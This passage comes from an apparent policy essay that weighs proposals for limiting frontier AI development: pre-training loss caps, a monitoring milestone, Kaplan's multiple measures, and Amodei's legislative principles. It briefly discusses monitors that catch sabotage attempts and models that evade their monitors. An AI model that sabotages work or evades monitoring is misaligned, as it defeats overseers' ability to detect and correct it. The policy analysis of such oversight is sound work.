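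The number would be something of a guess. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit set at a loss of 0.70 might take effect just before a dangerous ability appears or well after.

Defining the milestone looks harder still. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out for signs of trouble. Unless the proposal specifies what share of sabotage attempts a new monitor must catch, and with how many false alarms, each company would decide for itself when it had reached the milestone. Those figures would give the proposal an acceptance criterion, though for a company's monitoring rather than for a particular model. Larsen and colleagues consider a loss limit harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case (an argued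 demonstration that a system is safe), because loss is a concrete metric. By the same reasoning, the milestone is the weaker half of Pachocki's proposal.

Kaplan's reply for Anthropic included evidence that loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives the figures, which compare the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index.

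| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on pre-training loss set at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Mowshowitz notes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's pre-training loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of the progress in those years came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which a limit on loss would not have restricted.

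Kaplan also warns that a limit could make matters worse by pushing companies towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Companies could also spend the wait finding better ways to train, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, and then advance faster once the limit moved.

Kaplan would use several measures: a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The second is the most closely related to safety, because if a model can evade its monitors, a clean monitoring record is little evidence that it is safe. But each measure would need a level, and there would have to be a rule for combining them. Without these, it would be unclear whether Model C's developer could continue if the model were within the limit on overall capability but evaded its monitors one time in fifty.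 The third measure also has a practical problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in a November post for the evaluation group METR that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

Somebody would also have to decide whether a company had met the condition. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on November 30 that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that the pause had hurt its competitive position. So a developer can stop when it wants to. But The Rupture Brief notes that their essay names no outside verifier, and a company losing ground to its rivals is poorly placed to judge whether its own monitoring is good enough. Kaplan's post does raise outside checks, including evaluators embedded in the companies.

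Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to put such checks into law. He set out his proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026 and summarised in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Qualified third parties would test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei, like Russell, compared this to aircraft inspections. But aircraft inspectors already have a long list of requirements that define "unacceptable", while Amodei's agency would have to write its own.

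Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it used a much stronger model to help build the next one. It would be easy to check whether the company had waited, but someone would still have to define "much stronger". A wait of fixed length also ends on schedule whatever the evaluators have found. The wait becomes a safety condition only if the government can extend it or block the next training run, and then officials need a criterion for doing so.

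Amodei also argues that obeying an AI law should not shield a company from liability if it fails to take reasonable care, the standard in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. Keeping that liability is sensible if legislators expect their first criteria to be too weak, as they may well be, because a company that met a weak criterion could still lose in court. He also wants any federal law to be mostly a minimum that states may exceed.

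Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on liability and the role of the states, but they disagree about how safe is safe enough. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz thinks even the practices Anthropic wants others to copy are "woefully inadequate". Both could support a law that forbade unacceptable risk, but they would probably disagree about the first model an agency judged under it.
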